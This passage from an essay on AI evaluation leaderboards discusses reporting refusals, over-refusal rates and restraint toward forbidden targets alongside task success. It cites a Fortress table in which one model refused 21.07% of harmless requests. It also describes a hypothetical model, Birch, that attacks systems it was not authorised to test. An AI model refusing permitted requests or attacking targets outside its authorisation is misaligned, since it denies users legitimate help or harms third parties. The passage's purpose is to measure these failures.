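Access is a harder problem than money, because only the developer of a closed model can supply a version with reduced safeguards. CAISI had versions of the closed models with their filters off, but a small company that publishes a leaderboard may not get them. It can still report how many tasks a model attempted and how many it solved, along with the range of scores the model could have got if it had attempted the tasks it refused.

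### Why readers will still want one rank

The other objection is that publishing four results changes little, because readers and journalists will turn them into one ranking. This can happen easily. Scale AI's Fortress, for example, scores both risk and over-refusal but ranks models by risk alone. One version of the table, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first with a risk score of 12.96, although it refused 21.07% of harmless requests, the most of any model listed. OpenAI's o3 came next, with a risk score of 16.01, and refused 7.42%. Scale AI counted the two as tied for first on risk, so a reader who looked at both columns would have had good reason to prefer o3.

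Publishers can't stop readers from combining scores, but they can show how the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a publisher combines Alder's and Birch's authorised solves (38 and 50) with the share of forbidden targets each left alone (96% and 59%). Birch comes first if restraint counts for less than about 24% of the total; otherwise Alder does. A hospital could reasonably choose different weights from a company that tests sealed practice systems.

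A publisher could also require models to meet a minimum standard before ranking them. If that standard were leaving at least 90% of forbidden targets alone, Birch would not be ranked, however many tasks it solved. The publisher would still produce a single list, but a model couldn't make up for attacking other people's systems by finding more flaws in the client's.
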